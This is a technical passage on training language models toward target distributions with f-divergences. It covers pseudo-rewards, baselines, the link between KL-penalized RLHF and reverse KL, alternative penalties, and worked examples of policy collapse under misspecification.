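A text with zero probability under the target has pseudo-reward −f′(∞). The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far π and p each are from their average, m = (π + p)/2. The generator in the table gives KL(π‖m) + KL(p‖m). This is twice the usual definition, which only doubles the step size.

Every pseudo-reward in the table rises with w or stays level, so a more underproduced text never gets a lower pseudo-reward than a less underproduced one. This is true of all f-divergences, because the derivative of a convex function never decreases. Conversely, Wang and colleagues proved that any differentiable, increasing function of w is the correct weight for some f-divergence. Choosing an f-divergence therefore means choosing how steeply the pseudo-reward rises with w, and over which range.

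For forward KL, the pseudo-reward is linear. A text that the policy produces 100 times too rarely receives a pseudo-reward of 100, while all overproduced texts receive between 0 and 1, so almost all of the variation is among underproduced texts.

The reverse-KL pseudo-reward is logarithmic in w, so doubling w always adds 0.69 and halving it always subtracts 0.69. Relative to a perfect match, a hundredfold shortage raises the pseudo-reward by 4.6 and a hundredfold excess lowers it by 4.6. The pseudo-reward has no lower limit, so texts that are extremely unlikely under the target can dominate an update.

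For total variation, the pseudo-reward is a step function. It depends only on whether the policy produces a text too often or too rarely, so a text whose probability is 1% below the target gets the same value as one whose probability is 100 times too low.

Jensen–Shannon gives a value that grows like log w minus a constant when w is large, so a hundredfold shortage (w = 100) gets 3.9. As w approaches 0, the value levels off at −0.69, which is also what forbidden texts get.

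The α-family's pseudo-reward depends on w through the factor w^(1−α). At α = ½ the pseudo-reward is 2(√w − 1), which is 18 when w = 100 and never falls below −2. The pseudo-reward approaches the straight line of forward KL as α approaches 0, and the logarithm of reverse KL as α approaches 1. But with a filtered target and α near 1, the factor is 0 for every invalid text and close to 1 for every valid one unless w is extreme. At α = 0.999, a valid text with w = 25 has a factor of only 1.003. As Kruszewski and colleagues point out, the update is then nearly the same as REINFORCE with a pass/fail reward.

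When the policy is close to the target, w is near 1 for all texts and most of these differences disappear. The slope of the pseudo-reward at w = 1 is f″(1), which is 1 for both KL divergences and the α-family, and ½ for Jensen–Shannon. These divergences therefore give approximately the same gradient, apart from step size. Total variation is an exception because its pseudo-reward jumps from −½ to ½ at w = 1. Two texts can get opposite pseudo-rewards even when the policy almost matches the target, so the noise in the updates doesn't fade as the policy gets closer.

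### Baselines and the sign of the update

In a policy gradient, one can subtract a constant B, the baseline, from every reward without changing the average update. The reason is that probabilities always sum to one:

E[ ∇log π(y) ] = Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting B from the pseudo-reward changes the average gradient by B times this quantity, which is zero. B may depend on the prompt and on the current policy, but it must not depend on the sampled text whose pseudo-reward it adjusts.

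Go and colleagues give a second proof that is specific to f-divergences. Adding any multiple of t − 1 to the generator f(t) leaves the divergence unchanged, so f(t) − B(t − 1) generates the same divergence as f(t). Its derivative is f′(t) − B, and the theorem holds for it too, so f′ and f′ − B must give the same gradient. The pseudo-reward −f′ becomes −f′ + B, which adds B instead of subtracting it, but B can be any positive or negative number.

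The same argument explains an apparent mismatch in the table. As α approaches 0, the α-family's pseudo-reward approaches w − 1 and its f′(∞) approaches 1, but the forward-KL row lists w and 0. The limiting generator and the one in the forward-KL row differ by t − 1, so both give forward KL, and their pseudo-rewards differ only by a baseline of 1.

For forward KL, 1 is a natural baseline because w averages exactly 1 under the policy: Σ π · (p/π) = Σ p = 1. Without a baseline, a forbidden text gets a pseudo-reward of 0, so sampling it has no direct effect, and it loses probability only when other texts gain. With the baseline, its pseudo-reward is −1, so each sample of it directly lowers its probability. For any differentiable generator, subtracting f′(1) from f′ instead makes the pseudo-reward zero wherever policy and target agree. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) builds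 this shift into losses that also work on samples from older policies.

A common baseline is the average pseudo-reward of several texts sampled for the same prompt. If that average includes the text being adjusted, the baseline depends on the text and the proof no longer applies. Kruszewski and colleagues note that this full average is biased and use the leave-one-out average, which includes only the other texts. The bias is mild because, with n texts per prompt, subtracting the full average gives exactly (n − 1)/n times the result of subtracting the leave-one-out average. At n = 4, the expected update points in the right direction but is a quarter too short.

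Putting these pieces together, with R(y) = −f′(π(y)/p(y)) for the pseudo-reward and η for the step size, the update for a sampled text is

θ ← θ + η · (R(y) − B) · ∇log π(y)

The original f-DPG paper, by Go and colleagues, has a sign error in its pseudocode. Algorithm 1 adds f′(π/p) · ∇log π to the parameters, which by the paper's own theorem increases the divergence. The term should be subtracted instead. The passage on baselines also drops a minus sign, where it equates the gradient of the divergence with the average of R(y) · ∇log π(y). These are most likely printing errors, since divergences fell in the paper's experiments, and the later paper by Kruszewski and colleagues has the correct sign. The mistake is easy to spot with forward KL, where f′(π/p) is −w, so the printed update lowers the probability of every valid text it samples, and lowers it most for the texts that the policy underproduces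 most.

### The four-text example

In the earlier example, the base model is a = (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05), and the filtered target, which keeps only texts 3 and 4, is p = (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25).

Training starts at π = a, where w is 0 for both invalid texts and 1/0.2 = 5 for both valid ones. Every pseudo-reward therefore takes two values, one for invalid texts and a higher one for valid texts. Subtracting the lower value as a baseline leaves a pass/fail reward times a positive constant, which is 5 for forward KL, log 6 ≈ 1.79 for Jensen–Shannon and 1 for total variation. Reverse KL is unusable because its value for invalid texts is −∞. All the usable divergences initially push the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE with a pass/fail reward.

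They start to differ once the policy no longer keeps the base model's odds between valid texts, which happens quickly. In the idealized softmax policy that Sinha and colleagues studied, the expected update changes the parameter of text y in proportion to π(y) · (R(y) − R̄), where R̄ is the average pseudo-reward. As with any pass/fail reward, the parameter of the more common valid text increases more, so the odds between texts 3 and 4 grow beyond 3 to 1.

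Now take a policy for which this has gone much further, π = (0.2, 0.1, 0.69, 0.01):

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Policy π | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL (equal to w) | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 25 |
| Reverse KL | −∞ | −∞ | −0.92 | 2.22 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.04 | 2.56 |
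| α-divergence, α = ½ | −2 | −2 | 0.09 | 8 |

Text 3 is close to its target, while the policy produces text 4 only a twenty-fifth as often as it should. All the pseudo-rewards except total variation's are clearly higher for text 4 than for text 3. But the policy samples text 4 only 1% of the time, so its effect on the average update also depends on how large its pseudo-reward is. In the idealized softmax policy, the expected changes in the four parameters are proportional to these numbers:

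| Divergence | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.24 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.11 | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Total variation | −0.14 | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.003 |

The forward-KL row is p − π, and it is the only row in which text 4 gains more than text 3. In the other two rows, most of the probability taken from invalid texts goes to text 3, because the policy already samples it often. Text 4 loses probability at first, because its parameter rises by less than the average over texts, weighted by the policy's probabilities. With total variation and exact gradients, text 4 starts to gain once text 3's probability passes 0.75, because text 3's pseudo-reward then switches to −0.5.

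The large weight on text 4 also makes forward KL noisy. The pseudo-reward w has an average of 1 and a variance of

0.3 · (0 − 1)² + 0.69 · (1.09 − 1)² + 0.01 · (25 − 1)² = 0.30 + 0.01 + 5.76 = 6.07

so its standard deviation is about 2.5. Text 4 accounts for 95% of the variance, compared with 39% for Jensen–Shannon and 0.4% for total variation. A constant baseline can't remove this noise, because it shifts every pseudo-reward by the same amount. In a batch of 100 samples, text 4 appears once on average, and that one sample supplies a quarter of the batch's total weight. But 37% of such batches contain no copy of text 4, and 26% contain two or more. The average gain of 0.24 for text 4 comes almost entirely from these rare samples, so a single batch can miss it completely or overshoot it by a factor of two or more.

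## Reward maximization with a KL penalty as the reverse-KL case

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the policy to earn a high score from a reward model without moving too far from the base model. The usual objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖a), with y sampled from π

Developers also use this objective for mathematics and code, with a verifier in place of the reward model. Maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to the tilted target, although the target does not appear explicitly in J.

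### The identity

The tilted target is p(y) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so log p(y) = log a(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this into the reverse KL gives

KL(π‖p) = E[ log π(y) − log p(y) ] = KL(π‖a) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

The first two terms on the right add up to −J(π)/β. Multiplying by β and rearranging,

J(π) = β · [ log Z − KL(π‖p) ]

Neither β nor Z depends on the policy, so any change that raises J lowers KL(π‖p), and vice versa. The divergence is zero only at π = p, so J reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at the tilted target p. The identity holds for every policy, so even when the model can't represent p, the policy with the highest J among those it can represent is the closest to p in reverse KL.

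Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues proved in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) that maximizing reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence to a target distribution. They note that an influential 2019 paper on RLHF had briefly mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it.

The four-text example can be used to check that J = β · (log Z − KL), where KL is the model's reverse KL to the tilted target. With β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for valid texts and 0 for the others, Z = 0.8 + 0.2 · e² = 2.28 and log Z = 0.823. The base model has an average reward of 0.2 and no KL penalty, so J = 0.2. Its reverse KL to the tilted target is 0.423, so the formula also gives 0.5 · (0.823 − 0.423) = 0.2. At the optimum, the reverse KL to the tilted target is zero and J is 0.5 · 0.823 ≈ 0.41.

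| Policy | Average reward | KL(π‖a) | J(π) | KL(π‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted target | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.42 |
| Filtered target | 1 | 1.61 | 0.195 | 0.43 |
| Texts 3 and 4 equally often | 1 | 1.75 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Always text 3 | 1 | 1.90 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The last column rises as J falls from row to row. The filtered target has perfect validity but scores slightly below the untrained base model, because at this β the penalty slightly exceeds the gain in reward.

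### The same gradient

The general theorem for f-divergences leads to the same conclusion. For f(t) = t log t, the derivative is log t + 1, so

∇KL(π‖p) = E[ (log(π(y)/p(y)) + 1) · ∇log π(y) ] = E[ (log(π(y)/a(y)) − r(y)/β + log Z + 1) · ∇log π(y) ]

The constant log Z + 1 is the same for every text and drops out like any baseline. Multiplying by −β leaves

−β · ∇KL(π‖p) = E[ (r(y) − β log(π(y)/a(y))) · ∇log π(y) ]

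The right side is the standard policy gradient for a reward with a KL penalty, and the factor β only rescales the step. Go and colleagues use this derivation to show that RLHF is a special case of f-DPG.

With reverse KL, the normalizer Z drops out of the gradient because the logarithm turns it into an added constant. This doesn't happen with the other divergences. For forward KL, Z scales the pseudo-reward, so it affects how much weight each prompt gets. For total variation and Jensen–Shannon, Z helps determine which texts count as produced too rarely, so training needs an estimate of it.

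The equivalence holds for the exact gradient, but training code that misuses an estimate of the KL penalty can compute a biased one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that biased gradients could make training unstable or even collapse, while unbiased ones produced models that did better both on tasks like those in training and on others. GX-Chen and colleagues write that GRPO, a widely used algorithm that helped train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, may have estimated a forward-KL penalty where its developers intended a reverse one. A run described as KL-penalized may therefore not be training toward the tilted target.

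### Where reinforcement learning and distribution matching differ

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues concluded that KL-penalized training is both reward maximization and distribution matching, while DPG is only distribution matching. Both algorithms multiply ∇log π(y) by a number that depends on the policy. With a KL penalty, that number is r − β log(π/a). Its gradient averages to zero over samples from the policy, so a program can treat the penalized reward as fixed.

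DPG uses P/π in place of the reward, and the second term does not vanish. The average of P(y)/π(y) over the policy's samples is Z, the sum of P(y) over all texts, for every policy that can produce all the texts in the target. Maximizing this average would therefore not favor any of these policies over another. The DPG update reduces the forward KL, even though it has the same form as a reward-maximizing step.

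They also contrast how the targets arise. In DPG the developer chooses any score function P, whereas a KL penalty restricts the target to a form set by the reward and by a β with no clear meaning. I think this contrast is weaker than it sounds, because any target that gives nonzero probability to the same texts as the base model is a tilted target for the reward r(y) = β log(P(y)/a(y)). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which a reward of this kind makes the KL-penalized optimum exactly a mixture of two Gaussians chosen beforehand. Even the target with half its biographies about women has this form once its λ is known. But ordinary reward maximization has no step for finding λ, and a target that gives zero probability to some of the base model's texts would need rewards of −∞.

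At any given parameter setting, estimating either approach's gradient from samples is the same statistical task, and the estimates are noisy. Techniques for reducing that noise therefore carry over from reinforcement learning. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues tested one such technique, a baseline. For DPG with unnormalized scores, the natural baseline is Z, which stays the same throughout training, so estimates of it can use samples from every earlier policy. They trained GPT-2 to produce only texts containing the word "amazing". With batches of 256 texts, DPG with the baseline needed about a million samples before half of its texts contained the word, while DPG without it never reached half.

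In the same paper, KL-penalized training lost more diversity than DPG across six tasks and was very unstable. The KL-penalized runs had a tilted target and the DPG runs had a filtered one, so this comparison does not show that reverse KL caused these problems. Separating the effect of the divergence from that of the target requires holding the target fixed.

### Keeping the target and changing the divergence

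Because of this identity, a developer with a reward and a β already has a target distribution, even if it was never written down, and can try to reach it by minimizing another divergence. Go and colleagues did this in their sentiment task, where all runs had the same tilted target. The reverse-KL run was ordinary KL-penalized training, and the others minimized forward KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence. *f-PO* (2024) applies the same idea to offline training, which uses a fixed set of human comparisons instead of fresh samples from the policy. It minimizes an f-divergence to its target, the optimal RLHF policy.

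Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, object that the approach of Go and colleagues adds complexity because the user must define a target distribution and estimate its normalizing constant, Z. Defining the target adds little complexity here, since the reward and β already define it. Estimating Z does add complexity, which KL-penalized training avoids.

### Pass/fail rewards

Without a KL penalty, a pass/fail reward gives the same expected reward to every distribution that produces only valid texts. In the example, these distributions include the filtered target, the even split and a policy that always produces text 3.

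Any positive β removes the tie. Among always-valid distributions, J is highest for the filtered target because it is closest to the base model. J for the filtered target exceeds J for always producing text 3 by 0.288β, which is 0.144 at β = 0.5 but only about 0.003 at β = 0.01. Dymetman points out that the corresponding gap in reverse KL to the tilted target stays at 0.288 for every β, since the difference in J is that gap multiplied by β.

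As β goes to zero, the tilted target converges to the filtered one. Write p_v for the filtered target and p for the tilted target. On valid texts, the ratio p_v/p has the constant value Z/(A₁ · exp(1/β)), and Z = A₀ + A₁ · exp(1/β), so

KL(p_v‖p) = log( 1 + (A₀/A₁) · exp(−1/β) )

In the example, this is 0.43 at β = 0.5, 0.07 at β = 0.25 and 0.0002 at β = 0.1. Dymetman proved this convergence in forward KL, which is stronger than the convergence in total variation that Kruszewski and colleagues had proved.

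The reversed divergence, KL(p‖p_v), does not converge. It is infinite at every β above zero because the tilted target p still gives some probability to invalid texts, while p_v gives them none. For the same reason, KL(π‖p_v) is infinite for every policy π that a standard language model can represent, so it is the same for a policy that is valid 99.9% of the time as for one that is valid 20% of the time. Changing β does not help, because KL(π‖p_v) does not depend on β. Go and colleagues therefore left reverse KL out of their experiments with filtered targets.

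Forward KL, total variation, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences with α below 1 all stay finite for the filtered target, so a developer can use any of them to train toward it directly. With reverse KL, the developer can only approach it through tilted targets with ever smaller β. Dymetman argues that this can make the policy collapse onto a few valid texts if it cannot represent the filtered target.

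### An f-divergence as the penalty

In f-DPG, the f-divergence measures the distance to a target that stays fixed:

minimize D_f(π‖p)

Other papers put an f-divergence in the place of the KL penalty, where it measures the distance to the base model:

maximize E[r(y)] − β · D_f(π‖a)

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies this penalized objective for the whole family of f-divergences. With reverse KL, maximizing the penalized reward is the same problem as fitting the target distribution, by the identity above. With other divergences the two problems differ, because changing f in the penalty moves the optimum, while changing f in the fitting problem leaves the target unchanged. They are easy to confuse because both look like "RLHF with another divergence".

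Wang, Jiang and colleagues derive the new optimum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Where the optimum gives every text a positive probability, the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) satisfies r(y) − β f′(π(y)/a(y)) − λ = 0, and so

π(y) = a(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β )

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′. For reverse KL the inverse is an exponential, and the result is the tilted target. For forward KL, f′(t) = −1/t, and the optimum is

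π(y) = β · a(y) / (λ − r(y)), with λ larger than every reward

GX-Chen and colleagues obtained the same formula. The multiplier has to shift the reward inside the function. Wang, Jiang and colleagues first give a simpler formula, which applies the function to the unshifted reward and then divides by a normalizing constant. This works for reverse KL but not in general. With a forward-KL penalty and a reward of 0, the simpler formula would require dividing by zero.

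In the four-text example, the two penalties give these validities at the optimum:

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.447 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.922 |
| 0.01 | above 0.9999 | 0.992 |

At β = 0.5, the two penalties give nearly the same result. At β = 0.1, the forward-KL penalty leaves 7.8% of the probability on invalid texts, compared with 0.02% for the reverse-KL penalty. For small β, invalid probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward-KL penalty and exponentially in 1/β under the reverse-KL penalty. Using the same β for two penalties in an experiment therefore gives them different optima.

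Text 3 is still three times as likely as text 4 under both penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues proved that neither KL penalty changes the odds between texts with equal rewards. The same is true for the other penalties the general formula covers, because the ratio π(y)/a(y) depends only on the text's reward. With a pass/fail reward, this ratio has one value for valid texts and another for invalid texts, and the validity determines both values. All these penalties therefore have the same optimum at equal validity. If one of them yields more varied correct answers in an experiment at equal validity, the cause must be the training process or the limits of the model.

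When rewards are graded, a forward-KL penalty does not guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) groups solutions into strategies and bounds the total probability that the optimum gives to strategies other than the best-rewarded one. If the best-rewarded strategy has probability s under the base model and its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least Δ, the others together get at most β(1 − s)/Δ. With β = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1, this is less than 1%.

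This may seem odd for a divergence with a reputation for covering the whole distribution. But the distribution it covers here is the base model, and at small β the penalty does not weigh enough to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that the choice of penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. They also proved that the gradient of the forward-KL-penalized objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. A short calculation shows what takes its place. If q is the optimum and t(y) = π(y)/q(y), then the objective at π falls short of its maximum by

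β · Σ a(y) · ( t(y) − 1 − log t(y) )

Like a divergence, this sum is zero only when π = q, but it weights each text by its probability under the base model. KL(q‖π) uses the text's probability under q instead.

### Penalties that treat correct answers separately

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the fact that both KL penalties leave the optimum short of full validity whenever the base model makes mistakes. With a pass/fail verifier, the forward KL from the base model splits into three parts: a cost for changing the validity, a cost for changing the odds among correct answers, and a cost for changing the odds among incorrect ones. The paper's method, CoKL, keeps only the cost for correct answers. Its objective is

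validity of π − β · KL(a⁺‖π⁺)

where a⁺ and π⁺ are the base model and the policy restricted to correct answers. A policy can maximize both terms at once, by producing only correct answers and keeping the base model's odds among them. The optimum is therefore the filtered target for every β above zero. A penalty can thus lead to the same distribution as f-DPG with a filtered target, provided that it does not penalize the change in validity.

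Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, took a different approach with DPH-RL, a method for mathematics and database queries. Their starting point is the penalized objective with a general f-divergence, but they apply the penalty only to some prompts:

1. Before training, the base model answers each prompt several times. Prompts that it almost always answers correctly go into a "near-perfect" set, and the rest into an "exploration" set.
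2. For each near-perfect prompt, the base model produces one more answer. The prompt stays in the set only if that answer is correct.
3. On exploration prompts, the policy trains on the reward alone, with no penalty.
4. On near-perfect prompts, it trains on the divergence from the base model alone, with no reward. The divergence is forward KL in one version and Jensen–Shannon in the other.

The forward-KL version amounts to supervised training on stored answers from the base model, which Li, Zhou and colleagues compare to rehearsal. If the stored answer is the one that passed the check in step 2, it is a sample from the filtered target for that prompt. Training on near-perfect prompts then fits the filtered target by forward KL, although the method starts from a penalty. On exploration prompts, all distributions that produce only valid answers again score equally, because nothing in the objective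 favors the base model's relative probabilities.

In tests on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, DPH-RL outperformed GRPO both on single attempts and on the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the lack of variety in answers after standard training partly to reverse KL, which they say in theory forces the policy toward a single high-probability solution. At the optimum, however, a reverse-KL penalty keeps the base model's odds between equally rewarded answers, though their description may still fit what happens during training. Their results support rehearsing problems that the model can already solve, but are weaker evidence about which divergence is best for fitting a fixed target.

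*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses f-divergences in a third way, distinct from measuring the distance to a fixed target or penalizing departure from the base model. Its method, f-GRPO, estimates the divergence between two distributions of answers, one favoring above-average rewards and the other favoring below-average rewards.

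## Why different divergences give different models

All the divergences compared so far have their minimum at the target if the policy can represent it, though reverse KL is usable only if the target gives every text some probability. Yet training with different divergences produces different models. Kruszewski and colleagues give two possible reasons. The target may lie outside the family of distributions that the model can represent. The family is then misspecified, and each divergence has its own closest member. Or the model may be able to represent the target, but each divergence takes training along a different path, and some paths stall or end elsewhere.

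A better starting point or a slower schedule can fix a bad optimization path, but neither helps if the model cannot represent the target. In that case, the choice of divergence determines how the fitted model differs from the target.

### Why a language model cannot match every filtered target

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) begins with a filter that rejects every text containing the token "bad". Fine-tuning on texts that pass makes the token rarer but never removes it completely, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Setting the token's probability to zero at each step and rescaling the others does remove it, but this gives the wrong distribution over valid texts.

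Suppose the base model opens with A or B equally often, then writes "bad" 80% of the time after A and never after B. Valid texts that open with A make up 10% of its output, and those that open with B make up 50%. The filtered target therefore opens with A one time in six. A model that only blocks "bad" still opens with A half the time. To match the target, its first-token probabilities would have to account for how often each opening later leads to "bad".

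For some filters, no practical model can compute such probabilities. Kim and colleagues prove this assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Their base model writes a hard puzzle and then a guess at its solution, and the filter passes the text if the guess is right. Under the filtered target, a puzzle has a probability above zero exactly when it has a solution. With an autoregressive model, we can compute the puzzle's probability quickly by multiplying token probabilities. If such a model matched the target, we could use it to find out quickly whether a puzzle is solvable, which contradicts the assumption.

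The theorem concerns exact equality and a filter built for the purpose, so it does not establish how closely a model can approximate an ordinary target. Dymetman notes that researchers suspect a model cannot match the target even when the filter only checks for one specific word, but this has not been proved.

### Filtering again at generation time

Kim and colleagues' remedy, GUARD, trains a policy toward the filtered target and then samples from it until a text passes the filter. Every output is then valid, so training only has to make valid texts common and get their relative frequencies right.

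Forward KL measures both. Let m be the policy's validity and π⁺(y) = π(y)/m its distribution over valid texts, which is also the distribution of GUARD's outputs. The target p contains only valid texts, and on those π = m · π⁺, so

KL(p‖π) = −log m + KL(p‖π⁺)

Neither term can be negative, so both are small when the forward KL is small. The first term determines how many draws GUARD needs per text, which is 1/m on average. The second measures how far the outputs are from the target. For the untrained base model, the second term is zero, so the forward KL equals the first term.

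In one experiment, the task was to generate 30-token texts containing the word "amazing" with Gemma-2B, a small open language model. Training with DPG, which minimizes forward KL, raised the success rate from about 0.23% to 41.6%. In another experiment, the task was to write a very positive last sentence for stories with negative openings, using a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories. The success rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

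Prompting Gemma-2B to use the word "amazing" also raised the success rate, but the resulting texts were less varied than the target's and tended to put the word near the beginning. Kim and colleagues measured the average similarity between texts, which was 0.365 for the target, 0.372 for GUARD with DPG, and 0.488 for GUARD with prompting alone. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy resembles the target.

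GUARD must run the verifier on every text the model generates, which is fast for a word check but can be slow for a proof checker. If the verifier wrongly accepts or rejects a text, GUARD does too.

### How α trades validity against variety

Kruszewski and colleagues derive a similar split for every α-divergence with α between 0 and 1. For a filtered target, the definition of an f-divergence gives

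D_α(π‖p) = Σ p · f(π/p) + (1 − m)/(1 − α)

where the sum runs over valid texts and the last term is the charge for invalid ones. The generator is f(t) = (t^α − αt − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1)). Over valid texts, π sums to m and p sums to 1, so

Σ p · f(π/p) = ( Σ p^(1−α) · π^α − αm − (1 − α) ) / (α(α − 1))

Over the same denominator, the charge for invalid texts is −α(1 − m). Adding it cancels every term in the numerator except the sum and −1. Substituting π = m · π⁺ then gives

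D_α(π‖p) = (1 − m^α · C_α) / (α(1 − α)), with C_α = Σ p^(1−α) · (π⁺)^α

C_α measures how closely π⁺ matches p among valid texts. It equals 1 if π⁺ = p and is smaller otherwise. For a fixed α, minimizing the divergence means maximizing m^α · C_α.

When α is close to 1, C_α is approximately 1 − (1 − α) · KL(π⁺‖p). Taking logarithms, the policy that minimizes the divergence is then roughly the one that maximizes

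log m − (1 − α) · KL(π⁺‖p)

At α = 0.99, raising validity from 0.90 to 0.91 outweighs one extra nat of divergence among valid texts. As α approaches 1, only validity counts, as in REINFORCE with a pass/fail reward. Lowering β in KL-penalized training has a similar effect, although it changes the target rather than the divergence.

As α approaches 0, m^α is approximately 1 + α log m and C_α is approximately 1 − α · KL(p‖π⁺). The divergence therefore tends to −log m + KL(p‖π⁺), the identity GUARD is based on. The first term depends on validity and the second on the match among valid texts, and the two have equal weight in nats.

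Kruszewski and colleagues compare three policies on a space of three texts. The second text is invalid, and the target gives the other two a probability of 0.5 each.

| Policy | Validity | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 34.1 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10.3 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 10.6 |

If a model could represent only these three policies, minimizing forward KL would lead to the first, and minimizing either of the other two divergences would lead to the second. At α = 0.99, even the third policy, which almost never produces one of the valid texts, has a much lower divergence than the balanced first policy.

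A more lifelike restriction is a model that can change how often it uses a strategy but not how well it carries the strategy out. Suppose the base model uses strategies A and B equally often, and A succeeds 90% of the time and B 60%. Of its correct answers, 60% use A, so the filtered target uses A 60% of the time. If the policy uses A with probability s, m^α · C_α is proportional to 0.9 · s^α + 0.6 · (1 − s)^α, which is largest when

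s/(1 − s) = 1.5^(1/(1−α))

| α | Share of A | Share of B | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 60% | 40% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 2% | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 0.90 |

Every row has the same target. Forward KL keeps B at its share of the target, which makes validity 12 percentage points lower than always using A. At α = 0.9 the best policy almost never uses B. This improves validity on this prompt, but if the model also rarely uses B on other prompts, it will fail on those that only B can solve.

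### An experiment with 27 sequences

Dymetman built a misspecified example small enough to compute exactly. The vocabulary has three tokens (0, 1 and 2) and every text is three tokens long, so there are 27 texts. A text is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine texts. The base model generates a valid text 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, so each token's probabilities depend only on the previous token. It chooses the third token without access to the first, so it cannot represent the filtered target.

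Dymetman trained the policy by maximizing reward with a KL penalty, which minimizes the reverse KL to the tilted target. The table gives the entropy of the trained policy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over n texts has entropy log n. The filtered target has an entropy of about 2.0.

| β | Entropy | Most common texts |
|---|---|---|
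| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As β falls, validity rises to nearly 1, but the policy ends up far from the filtered target. Its total variation distance from the target settles near 0.67, although a direct search found a bigram policy at 0.37. Its forward KL from the target rises to about 6.3, compared with 1.02 for the best bigram policy by that measure. The pattern was the same with eight randomly generated base models, where the average distance at β = 0.02 was 0.70, compared with 0.36 for the policies found by direct search.

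The best bigram policy under forward KL is valid only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model's 35%. It reproduces how often each token follows the middle token in the target, but it picks the last token without access to the first. With three tokens of similar frequency, the first and last tokens match only a little more than a third of the time.

Of this policy's forward KL of 1.02 nats, −log 0.39 = 0.94 come from invalid texts and only about 0.08 from mismatch among valid ones. Filtering out its invalid texts would therefore give nearly the right distribution, at an average of 2.6 draws per valid text. But filtering the base model's outputs gives exactly the right distribution at 2.9 draws, so training would have gained almost nothing. The collapsed policy needs hardly any filtering, but filtering could not restore the texts it has lost.

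Dymetman attributes the collapse to misspecification, and part of it does follow from the bigram restriction. Since the last token depends only on the middle one, a policy that produces only valid texts must pair each middle token with a single first token. That allows at most three texts, such as 000, 111 and 222, so the policy must leave out at least six of the nine valid texts.

But it does not require giving up eight, because a bigram policy can come arbitrarily close to producing only 000, 111 and 222, in the base model's proportions. This policy would be just as valid as one that always produces 000, and closer to the base model, so its penalized reward would be higher at every β above zero. The three texts have about 51% of the target's probability, so the policy's total variation distance from the target would be 0.49. Misspecification can therefore account for a rise in this distance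 from 0.37 to at most 0.49. The rest of the rise, up to 0.67, comes from gradient ascent failing to find the best policy in the family.

### Collapse when the target is within reach

Dymetman also tried a policy in which each token can depend on all the earlier ones. Such a policy can match the filtered target exactly, but it still collapsed at small β when trained with exact gradients. Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially, so the result depended on the optimization path.

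The four-text example helps show why. In an idealized softmax policy, a pass/fail reward first widens the gap between common and rare valid texts, and the KL penalty then has to close it. Suppose training has removed the invalid texts and left text 3 at 0.99 and text 4 at 0.01, where the target has 0.75 and 0.25. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.01, the log-odds of text 3 over text 4 fall at a rate of only 0.0007. Under forward KL they fall at 0.48, about 700 times as fast. A factor of 100 comes from β, which makes the penalty weak compared with the reward that drives training. The remaining factor of 7 comes from the divergence itself, because reverse KL gives a rare text a pseudo-reward that grows only logarithmically with the ratio of its target probability to its current one.

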